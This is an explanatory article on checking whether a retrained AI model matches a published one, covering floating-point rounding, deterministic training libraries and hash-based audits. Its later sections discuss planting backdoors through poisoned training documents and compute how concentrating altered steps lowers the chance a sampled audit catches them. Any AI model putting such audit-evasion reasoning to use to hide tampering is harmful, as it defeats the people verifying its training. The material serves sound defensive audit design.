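# Bitwise, functional and behavioral equivalence as tests of a rebuilt AI model

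## What it means to rebuild a trained model, and why honest rebuilds differ

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them for days or months until the model does its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Rebuilding the model means running that training again from the data, code and settings the developer recorded. The new run produces a second file of weights, the rebuild. Somebody then has to decide whether the rebuild counts as the same model as the earlier one, the reference model.

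People may rebuild a trained model to check how it was made. When a developer publishes a model with the data it says it used, an outsider may want to verify that claim. An engineer may suspect that a faulty chip spoiled part of a training run. Some proposed international agreements on AI would have inspectors recompute samples of a data center's work to check whether its owner reported it truthfully. Programmers can check ordinary software simply by building it again and seeing whether every bit matches. With AI models, that check usually fails even when everyone involved is honest.

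### How a training run turns data into weights

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, which for a language model are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass the model computes, for every position in the text, a probability for each possible next token. The program condenses the result into a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that really came next. The backward pass then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These slopes together are the gradient. Finally the optimizer, the rule for updating, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

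w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the slope for that weight and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer sets. Most optimizers for language models also keep running averages of past gradients, so a developer who wants to resume a run exactly has to save those along with the weights. A saved state of a run is a checkpoint.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one such run in unusual detail. The model, built at the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The run took 80,957 steps, most of which processed about 4.7 million tokens and lasted about 28 seconds each. Every step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If a rebuild departs from the original at step 100, even in one digit of one weight, the remaining 80,857 steps all start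 from slightly different weights, and the differences can grow.

Training also involves randomness, in the initial weights and usually in the order of the documents. The program gets these random values from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. OPEN-1B used the seed 42.

The toolchain is everything between the recipe and the finished weights. It includes the data loader, which picks and orders the text, and the training code. Both run on a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to libraries of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. The toolchain also includes the compilers that translate the kernels into machine instructions, the drivers, the chips, and the network that connects the chips. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility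 is the New Copyleft*, gives a similar list of what jointly determines a model and adds the random numbers a run actually draws, which depend on how the work is spread over machines as well as on the seed.

### The rule in ordinary software

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a computer runs. Users mostly receive only the binary. If somebody has broken into the machine that compiles the code, the binary can contain malicious code even when the published source has none.

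Reproducible builds are the defense against this. According to the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* page, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. In practice, people compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different files that share a hash. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes how several parties can rebuild a program independently and agree on the correct result, so that any copy that deviates is suspect. By July 2017, more than 90 percent of the packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, built reproducibly.

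The same comparison is harder to interpret before a build is reproducible. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* points out that two binaries from the same source may differ only because one contains the time of compilation or the name of the user who ran it, and finding that out can take a lot of work. Programmers mostly removed these harmless differences, for example by replacing the clock time with a date taken from the source. This is better than agreeing on a list of differences to ignore, because no one has to judge how much deviation is acceptable.

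Hatta argues that AI should adopt this standard and treat training as a kind of compilation. Current rules for open AI do not require it. The top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires developers to release 17 components, including raw training data and intermediate checkpoints, but Hatta notes that even this does not ensure that a rebuild has the same bits. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI calls for enough information about the data that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system, but that phrase does not specify how to judge equivalence.

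### Why the order of a sum matters

Training broke the rule because of how computers handle fractions and large numbers. They store them in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent lie 8 apart. So 100,000,001 does not exist in this format, and the machine rounds it to 100,000,000. Now take three numbers and add them in two orders:

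(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction, while the second line keeps it. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the result. The machine rounded correctly each time, so neither line is a malfunction.

The example is extreme, and in a real run the two results typically differ only in the last digits. But training consists largely of long sums, including each entry of a matrix product, the loss and the gradient, and GPUs are fast because they split long sums into pieces. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes each way of splitting a sum as a tree. Adding n numbers always takes n − 1 additions, but the longest chain of additions that must wait for one another ranges from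 n − 1, if the machine adds the numbers one at a time, to about log₂ n, if it adds pairs, then pairs of pairs. For 4,096 numbers, the chain is 4,095 additions long in the first case and 12 in the second. Adding in pairs is much faster on parallel hardware, but it rounds in different places.

### Where two honest runs part ways

The shape of the summation tree depends on the kernel, which developers rarely choose themselves. Yang and colleagues find that the order of summation has the largest effect on the bits, followed by factors such as the precision of the partial sums. That order depends on how the kernel divides a matrix into tiles, which is chosen for speed. An autotuner, a program that times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, therefore also determines the order of summation. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the framework's documentation, warns that timing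 noise can cause one such search to select different algorithms on successive runs on the same machine. According to Yang and colleagues, even a driver update can change the bits, because the driver sometimes performs the last stage of translation into machine code.

New hardware has the same effect. GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, and libraries divide the work accordingly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100) and found that Nvidia's library used different kernels and summation orders on each, so the same language model computed slightly different scores for the next token. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* gives the same warning about running Intel's math library on different CPUs.

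Rounding also depends on how the compiler translates a multiplication followed by an addition. Many chips can do both in one instruction, a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. Separate instructions round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Separate instructions round it to 1.51 before subtracting, which gives 0, while the fused instruction gives 0.0029. Donaghy and colleagues found that compilers choose between fused and separate instructions differently on different chips. They also report that Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest floating-point values as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

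The number of GPUs matters too. Each GPU computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add these gradients together, so runs on 48 and 8 GPUs group the same terms differently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, warns that changing the number of GPUs or how the model is divided among them can alter the numerical results even when everything else is fixed.

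All these differences start in the last digits, but two others are much larger from the outset. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each use their own random number generator and produce unrelated sequences from the same seed, so runs on different devices have nothing in common from the first step. Conventional data loaders cause a similar problem, because the order of the batches depends on how many workers share the data. Someone who repeats a run on a smaller cluster may therefore train on a different sequence of text, even with the same files and seed.

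### Differences that repeat and differences that do not

Measurements from 2026 show that a GPU's forward pass is mostly repeatable, although people often attribute these differences to random GPU noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with standard software and no special settings. Repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work stayed the same. Different physical cards of the same GPU model, rented from two providers, also agreed in every bit. Changing the setup often changed the results, but in the same way each time. Moving between two older versions of Nvidia's software, 11.8 and 12.1, shifted the language model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed no bits on the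 A100.

The exception was a group of models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Cankaya traced it to kernels that use atomic addition, where many threads add their partial results to one place in memory in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on which threads are waiting for data, the temperature of the chip and other uncontrolled factors. The case is convincing because the same compressed model, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results with one kernel and varying results with another. Thinking Machines Lab reached a compatible view in September 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company observed that a typical forward pass contains no atomic addition, and that chatbots answer inconsistently mainly because the number of users sharing a batch keeps changing.

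But these findings are about running a finished model. Training adds the backward pass, where atomic additions are common. PyTorch's documentation lists four ways to compute attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. Two of these three have a deterministic version that the developer can switch on, and PyTorch disables the third when the developer requires determinism. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its large model of that name, that variation between training runs typically comes from sums accumulating in a varying order, often through atomic additions and mostly in the backward pass. AMD tested an eight-layer version of that model on its MI355X GPU by comparing the loss that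 two runs printed. Two of the model's custom components caused the losses to differ, both in the backward pass only. Because a printed loss is a coarse measure, the test could have missed smaller differences, but the two it found are very unlikely to be false positives.

Older experiments suggest how this affects a finished model. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times on a single machine with such operations switched on. They could not reproduce any of the 1,000 models, though all reached a similar loss. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers with the initial weights and data order held fixed. Test accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.027 when the seeds varied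 as well. The same mechanism applies to modern language models, but the figures do not carry over, because these were small models on software that is now old.

An honest rebuilder therefore faces two separate problems. Some differences are the same on every run, and these disappear once the rebuilder knows the exact setup and can use or imitate it. Others vary between runs, even on the original machine, and remain until somebody replaces the kernels that cause them.

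### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, and note that people often confuse the two. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as an H100 and a laptop processor. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction for its own summation routines, which a programmer can set to guarantee no reproducibility, identical results on one GPU, or identical results across GPUs.

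Determinism is the weaker property, and it is what a framework's "deterministic mode" provides. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. Two kernels can each be deterministic and still produce different results from each other on every run. This hardly matters to someone debugging a program on one cluster, but it matters a good deal to an outside auditor, who seldom has access to the developer's cluster.

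### Six criteria and two ways to be wrong

If the bits agree, the comparison is over. If they do not, or if nobody kept the records that would make them agree, the person comparing the models needs some other standard. Six are in use or under discussion:

1. Identical bits: every bit of the rebuild's weights equals the corresponding bit of the reference model's.
2. Close weights: the two sets of weights lie within a stated distance of each other.
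3. The same output on every input: no possible input exists on which the two models respond differently, a property known as functional equivalence.
4. Matching loss curves: the loss falls in the same way over the course of both runs, within a stated margin.
5. Matching evaluation scores: both models get about the same marks on the same tests.
6. Matching behavior item by item: the models agree on the individual questions, including the ones they get wrong, and do not merely reach the same total.

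Evaluation scores and item-by-item comparison both test for behavioral equivalence, which means that the two models differ by no more than a stated margin on a stated set of measurements.

Any of these tests can fail in two directions. It can reject an honest rebuild, one that followed the recipe and differs only through rounding and the like. Or it can accept a model that came from an altered toolchain, for instance one in which somebody tampered with the data loader or a damaged chip returned wrong numbers. For a criterion that measures some difference D between rebuild and reference and accepts everything up to a tolerance τ, the two error rates are

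false rejection = P(D > τ, given an honest rebuild)

false acceptance = P(D ≤ τ, given an altered toolchain)

A larger tolerance lowers the first and raises the second or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Requiring identical bits means setting τ = 0.

How bad the trade-off is depends on what D measures. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) reports that models trained on two types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. A test that compares accuracy would pass such a pair, but one that compares predictions under a strict tolerance would reject it, even though both models were trained honestly.

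The recipe partly determines which differences between rebuilds count as honest. The Reproducible Builds project lets a program's developers define which features of the environment matter. If the recipe for a model names the GPU type and the library versions, a rebuild on other hardware departs from it. If the recipe only says "train on GPUs", differences caused by the GPU type are honest, and the tolerance has to be wide enough to cover them. Cankaya, writing about finished models, argues for exact checks because an operator who changed the software can blame rounding as long as an inspector has to accept approximate matches.

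False rejection is also easier to measure than false acceptance. Anyone with enough computing power can estimate it by running the honest recipe several times and measuring the spread, though this takes a lot of computation for large models (a single run of OPEN-1B needed about four weeks on 48 GPUs). No such experiment exists for false acceptance, because it depends on the alteration, and an adversary who knows the test will pick one that it does not detect. The obvious candidate is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Donaghy and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a few data points are enough to plant one.

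## Identical bits: how they are obtained and what they prove

The strictest of the six criteria requires no judgment. An auditor computes a hash of the rebuild's weights and compares it with the hash of the reference model, and the rebuild passes only if the two are equal. An honest rebuild could therefore fail unless the training software removes every source of variation between honest runs. How hard that is depends on what may change between the two runs. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: repeating a run on exactly the same setup, changing the number of GPUs and the way they share the work, and moving to chips from another vendor. Large developers can already get identical bits in the first case, but the other two are much harder.

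### Deterministic modes on one cluster

Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, has a deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues list it as repeatable from run to run, with a reported 2 percent loss of speed. The results do not stay bitwise identical when the number of GPUs changes or the run moves to other hardware.

DeepSeek went further for its V4 model. According to Yang and colleagues, the company replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, with its own library, because cuBLAS picks a different kernel, and so a different order of summation, when the batch size changes. DeepSeek also removed the atomic additions from the backward pass. Each of the GPU's processing units now writes its partial sums to a separate buffer, and the program adds the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek also stopped the compiler from using shortcuts that change the arithmetic.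 With these changes, repeated runs agree in every bit, and an example gives the same result whatever other examples share its batch. The new matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the usual method in most of the important cases, so the changes do not seem to have slowed computation much.

### Fixing the order of every operation

The most direct way to get the same bits on different hardware is to prescribe one order for every sum and make all machines follow it. Gensyn's library RepOps (short for reproducible operators) works this way. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain it with matrix multiplication. The entry in row i and column j of the product of two matrices A and B is

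C_ij = A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_iK·B_Kj

The entries of the output matrix do not affect each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. Within a single entry, RepOps adds the K products one after another, so every machine rounds at the same places. This wastes some of the GPU's capacity, but less for large matrices, which have enough entries to use more of the chip. In tests with 32-bit arithmetic on a single Nvidia A100, training a Llama language model with about a billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch, and training DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, took 312 percent longer.

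For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to handle the other differences between machines. Their general rule is to make every machine behave like the least capable one. For example, the library makes Nvidia GPUs and CPUs treat the smallest values as zero because Apple's GPUs do. It never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on which processor computes it. To take an average, a CPU divides by the count, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last digit unless the count is a power of two. The OPEN-1B code therefore always multiplies by the reciprocal.

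Fixing the order of operations produces identical bits only if each addition and multiplication rounds the same way everywhere. The IEEE 754 standard specifies this rounding, but Arun and colleagues note that hardware follows it less widely for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones. At still lower precision, Rhyner and colleagues point out, vendors round the intermediate results of matrix multiplications differently, so two GPUs can follow the same order and still get different results. OPEN-1B avoids part of this problem because it does most of its matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers, whose sums need no rounding as long as they fit in the register. Gensyn chose 8-bit integers for speed.

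### A complete run: OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B is the largest test of this approach. An auditor with one device needs reproducible arithmetic and also has to feed the model the same text in the same order as 48 GPUs did.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore define the training data as a single sequence of text windows before any GPU receives its share. The text comes from four public collections of web pages, code and mathematics. One random number generator chooses which collection supplies the next document, a second shuffles the files within each collection, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. All three start from the run's seed and from fixed facts such as the collection's name. The program joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions. With R GPUs, window m then goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of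 m divided by R. Window 47 goes to GPU 47 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 7 in a cluster of 8, but the sequence of windows is the same in both clusters.

The remaining difficulty is the sum of the gradients. The 48 GPUs sat in six machines of eight, and in a typical step each GPU processed six small batches of four windows. To replay such a step, the auditor's program loads the state of the run just before it and takes the part of each GPU in turn:

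1. It computes the gradients of that GPU's six batches one after another and averages them.
2. It adds the results of the eight GPUs in a machine in ascending order and multiplies the sum by 1/8.
3. It combines the six machines' results m₁ to m₆ in the same pairs as the cluster did, ((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆), and multiplies by 1/6.
4. It lets the optimizer update the weights, computes a hash of the new state and compares it with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

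The program can write waiting results to disk and keep in memory only the two it is adding, so the job fits on an ordinary computer. Gensyn says its audit software runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, and common PC and ARM processors.

This procedure imitates a 48-GPU run on one device, and its result still depends on the number of GPUs it imitates. Training OPEN-1B from scratch on eight GPUs would process the text in the same order but group the gradients differently, so the bits would differ unless the software also imitated 48 GPUs.

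The hashes in the last step make a partial audit possible. Each hash covers a training step's data, the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the gradients. Gensyn also released full checkpoints, but only every 100 steps, so without the hashes an auditor would have nothing to compare with between checkpoints.

Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each restart, the team recomputed some steps from the last checkpoint and checked them against the earlier hashes, which is good evidence of repeatability on the original cluster. Rhyner and colleagues note that the OPEN-1B report includes no replay on a different number of devices. For now, the claim that such a replay would match rests on the design and on software that others can try.

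RepOps was much slower than ordinary PyTorch. On six machines, RepOps processed 217,500 tokens per second and PyTorch processed 1,136,000, which is 5.2 times as many. On one machine the factor was 6.8. It shrinks with more machines mainly because the slow network between them limits PyTorch more than RepOps. Both factors understate the slowdown because they leave out hashing and compare RepOps on 8-bit integers with PyTorch on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Hashing took about six seconds of every 28-second step, and including it raises the factor on six machines to 6.7. When both programs used the same 16-bit format, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one machine.

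Because training was slow, OPEN-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Its average score on the same benchmarks was 25.4, compared with 31.9. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by computing the hashes on the GPU, but the arithmetic accounts for most of the slowdown.

### Making the order irrelevant

*CertiSum* instead relies on exact summation. If a program computes a sum exactly and rounds only once, at the end, there is only one possible result, whatever the order of the additions or the vendor's way of rounding intermediate results. Programmers have long known how to do this, but one earlier library that did it made matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower. Rhyner and colleagues noticed that with very low-precision numbers, a GPU's normal arithmetic is usually exact already.

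Their method works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Those four bits can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. Once the program expresses two rows of such numbers in suitable units, all their entries are whole numbers, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, and so are the products. A GPU normally adds the products in the 32-bit format, which can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, without rounding. So if

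|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum can ever grow too large, and every order of addition gives exactly the same bits. (The program also checks that the scales themselves stay within range.)

Checking this condition directly would take about as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum records three numbers for each row while converting it to four bits: the sum L of the absolute values, the largest absolute value M, and the sum of squares Q. The sum above cannot exceed the smallest of L_a·M_b, M_a·L_b and √(Q_a·Q_b). For the short rows (3, 1, −2) and (4, 5, 1), the true value is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. The first two bounds are both 30 and the third is about 24.2, which is far below the limit, so the GPU's ordinary result must be exact. When these bounds are too loose, CertiSum tries two tighter ones that take more computation. If those also fail, it recomputes the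 entry exactly by a slower method.

On educational web text, 99.2 percent of the results needed no more than the available 24 bits. CertiSum still uses the slow method often, because it skips the check for attention and nearly all of the weight gradients and computes them exactly from the start. These operations make up 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

Splitting the work among GPUs needs two more precautions. A number's block determines its scale, so CertiSum assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix. Otherwise, the blocks would shift when the matrix is cut up differently. The GPUs also keep their partial sums exact until they have combined all of them.

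Rhyner and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with eight billion weights, which they trained for another 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. They used one GPU and then four on each platform, and two datasets, web text and computer code. The losses agreed in every bit at every step, and so did the final weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' ordinary software for the same number format, the losses on the two platforms differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1 percent and at worst by 20 percent.

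In a second experiment, on AMD chips only, the number of GPUs and the division of work changed every 40 steps. CertiSum again reproduced the single-GPU run exactly, while an otherwise similar program without exact sums diverged from its own single-GPU run right after the first change.

These runs were short. The cross-vendor test processed about 819,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what OPEN-1B processed in one typical step. Their shortness may not be a serious problem, because exact steps leave no small errors to build up. A longer run would mostly test whether the software handles rare values correctly. A more practical limit is that the developer has to train in this four-bit format on chips that support it.

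CertiSum slows training far less than RepOps does. On AMD GPUs, it made a step take 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer for larger inputs and 15.4 to 77.3 percent longer for smaller ones, compared with the same program without exact sums. At the larger sizes it was still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, and up to 1.24 times as fast, because four-bit arithmetic is quick. Training on code took 16 to 22 percent longer per step than training on web text, mostly because CertiSum had to do more checking and recomputing. Rhyner and colleagues did not measure the slowdown on Nvidia chips.

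### Recording the rounding or imitating the chip

An older method lets the auditor's GPU add in its own order and corrects the few results that come out differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper by Srivastava and two colleagues at Stanford, the trainer computes each layer of the model in 64-bit precision and then rounds the result to 32 bits. Rounding removes most of the differences between GPUs because they begin in the last digits. But two GPUs can still round differently when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values, just as 2.4999999 rounds to 2 and 2.5000001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in these cases.

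The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and about 100 for the classifier. Logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so almost all of the log went unused, but nobody could tell in advance which corrections would be needed.

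A dishonest trainer could exploit the log slightly, because n doubtful results allow 2ⁿ combinations of rounding choices and the auditor would accept any of them. Srivastava and her colleagues argue that a trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work. More fundamentally, Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits. The method has not been shown to work for training spread over several GPUs, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

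All of these methods require the developer to prepare for an audit before training starts. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by imitating the original GPU, including its peculiarities, on an ordinary CPU. Nvidia does not fully document how its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, add up their products, so the team worked it out with specially chosen inputs. In one test, they had the chip compute 1 − 1 + 2^−c and gradually shrank the last term. The point at which it vanished from the answer showed how many digits the chip keeps.

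The chips follow simple rules. With 16-bit inputs, Nvidia's Ampere generation adds eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding them. Simulators built on these rules matched the real chips in every bit across 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

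Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced a whole model or a training step. An auditor also needs to know how the software split a large multiplication into smaller ones. Yang and colleagues worked out part of this for cuBLAS. They probed the library from outside and wrote a replacement that matched its results bit for bit on three recent Nvidia GPUs, except in one case, which they attribute to a bug in cuBLAS. Attention and communication between GPUs would need similar work. No simulator can reproduce a run that used atomic additions, because the order in which the threads finished is not recorded.

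| Method | Repeated run | Different number of GPUs | Different hardware | Extra cost for the developer | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | Yes | No | No | 2% | In production use |
| RepOps, as used for OPEN-1B | Yes | One device can replay the original layout | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, CPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower | 1.61 billion weights, 80,957 steps |
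| CertiSum | Yes | Yes | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 11.8 to 60.5% (larger inputs) | 8 billion weights, 200 steps |
| Recorded rounding | Yes | Not tested | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times slower | 117 million weights |
| Hawkeye | Only if the original run was deterministic | Not covered | Nvidia results on a CPU | None | Single matrix multiplications |

### Finding where two runs part

When honest runs agree in every bit, any difference between two runs means that at least one departed from the recipe. The protocol in *Verde* uses this to settle disputes between two companies that a client pays to train the same model. If they return different weights, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, determines which company is wrong.

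The referee first looks for the step where the runs diverged. Hashing a model with eight billion weights takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3, so the companies do not hash every step. Suppose they trained for 80,000 steps and kept 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Comparing the checkpoints' hashes narrows the search to 4,000 steps. The companies rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 200. Two more reruns narrow it to 10 steps and then to one. Arun and colleagues calculate that each company reruns less than 6 percent of the training. With a hash for every step, as in OPEN-1B, the referee could find the first mismatch by comparing the hashes, without any of these reruns.

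The referee then searches within the step. A training step is a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each company sends a hash for each one. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the recipe. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a stage on which both had agreed. If they agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs, the referee computes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

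The protocol finds the correct result if at least one company is honest. If both cheat, the referee exposes only one and accepts the other's wrong model. The protocol also requires at least two complete training runs. That is expensive, but Arun and colleagues point out that a cryptographic proof of correct training, which would need no second run, costs at least 10,000 times as much as the training.

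### How much of a run an auditor has to replay

An outsider cannot easily pay for a second run to check OPEN-1B. At the speed the team measured on an eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues propose splitting the work among many volunteers, each certifying some of the steps.

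A partial audit detects tampering only if it replays an altered step. Suppose a developer secretly added documents to step 5,000. The published state after that step includes the effect of those documents, and step 5,001 follows correctly from that state. Replaying any step except 5,000 therefore produces a perfect match.

If an auditor replays a randomly chosen fraction c of the steps, each altered step escapes with probability 1 − c. With k altered steps, the chance of catching at least one is

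P = 1 − (1 − c)^k

With c = 1 percent, the auditor has a 1 percent chance of catching a single altered step and about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300. If the auditor replays 10 percent of the steps, 29 alterations are enough for a 95 percent chance. A small sample is therefore enough to expose a fault that affects the whole run, such as a data loader that regularly adds extra material, but it offers little protection against a single intervention. A typical step of OPEN-1B contained 1,152 text windows, so an attacker could easily fit a few poisoned documents into a single step. But the model might not retain a backdoor after seeing the documents only once, and repeating them in later steps would increase k.

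The formula also holds only if the auditor can start at any step, but OPEN-1B has full checkpoints only every 100 steps. To check a randomly chosen step, the auditor has to replay all the steps since the last checkpoint, about 50 on average. Checking 1 percent of the steps, scattered over the run, could therefore require recomputing almost half the run. Releasing every state would solve this, but at about 16 gigabytes each, the states would take up 1.3 petabytes.

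Replaying whole stretches from one checkpoint to the next takes less computation. The run has about 810 of these stretches, and replaying eight of them covers 1 percent of the steps. The chance of catching an alteration then depends on how many stretches contain one. If an attacker scatters 300 altered steps over 300 stretches, the chance is about 98 percent. It falls to between 3 and 4 percent if the steps are consecutive, because they then touch only three or four stretches.

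More auditors can check more of the steps, but if they choose at random, their choices will overlap. A hundred people who each replay 1 percent of the steps will together cover about 63 percent. They could cover every step by dividing the work, but each would then have to trust the others' reports.

### What a match proves

If somebody replays every step and all the hashes agree, they have shown that these operations, applied to these data from this starting point, produce exactly these weights. The match rules out undisclosed documents, extra training steps, and a damaged chip that changed a number. It also rules out small alterations that every test of the model's behavior might miss.

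Identical bits do not show that the training data are harmless. If a poisoned document in the published collection gave the original model a backdoor, every faithful rebuild will reproduce it. An auditor learns which documents went into the model, but OPEN-1B's collection contains 332 million of them, and nobody can read them all or reliably predict what a model will learn from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit, though it cannot remove a model's biases, tells the auditor exactly which ones may be present.

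The recipe can also be harmful, for example if the published code gives certain documents extra weight. A match does not show what happened before the published run, either. A developer could train with many different seeds, keep the model with some property it wanted and publish only that run. That run would pass every audit. The comparison also depends on the software used. RepOps is proprietary, and if a flaw in it affected both the original run and the replay, the hashes would still match.

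A mismatch is harder to interpret. Cryptographic hashes change completely when a single bit of the input changes, so they carry no information about the size or importance of a difference. While building OPEN-1B, Gensyn found that adding gradients on one device and adding them with Nvidia's standard communication library gave results that differed by about one part in 100 billion. A hash mismatch caused by a planted backdoor would look the same. The *Verde* procedure can trace either mismatch to a particular operation or batch of data, but someone still has to examine what happened there and decide whether it matters.

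## Weights that are close but not identical

If the hashes differ, a verifier can still compare the weights in the two files and accept a rebuild whose weights are close to those of the reference model. Rounding changes each calculation only slightly, so this test can work over a short stretch of training, but it mostly fails over a complete run because training magnifies small differences.

### Measuring the distance between two models

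A model with n weights is a list W = (w₁, …, w_n). The usual measure of how far a rebuild W′ lies from it is the Euclidean distance, which extends the distance between two points on a map to n dimensions:

‖W − W′‖ = √((w₁ − w′₁)² + … + (w_n − w′_n)²)

This distance grows with the number of weights and their size, so it is hard to interpret on its own. A relative distance divides it by a reference length, such as the length of W or the distance the weights moved during the training in question. A per-layer distance treats each layer separately, which helps if only one layer changed. Suppose an honest rebuild differs from the reference by a distance of 1 in each of 100 layers, so the total distance is √100 = 10. If an alteration triples one layer's distance to 3, the total rises only to √108, or about 10.4.

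A single distance also does not show where the weights differ. If a billion weights each differ by one millionth, the Euclidean distance is about 0.03, the same as if one weight differed by about 0.03 and all the others matched. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that several different checkpoints can therefore fall within the same verification threshold.

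### Why a complete rerun ends up somewhere else

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a change can affect training. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with every source of randomness fixed. They then retrained it after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training pictures, 2.33 after the second, and 10.42 after the third. The gap later narrowed, and the models finished at 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

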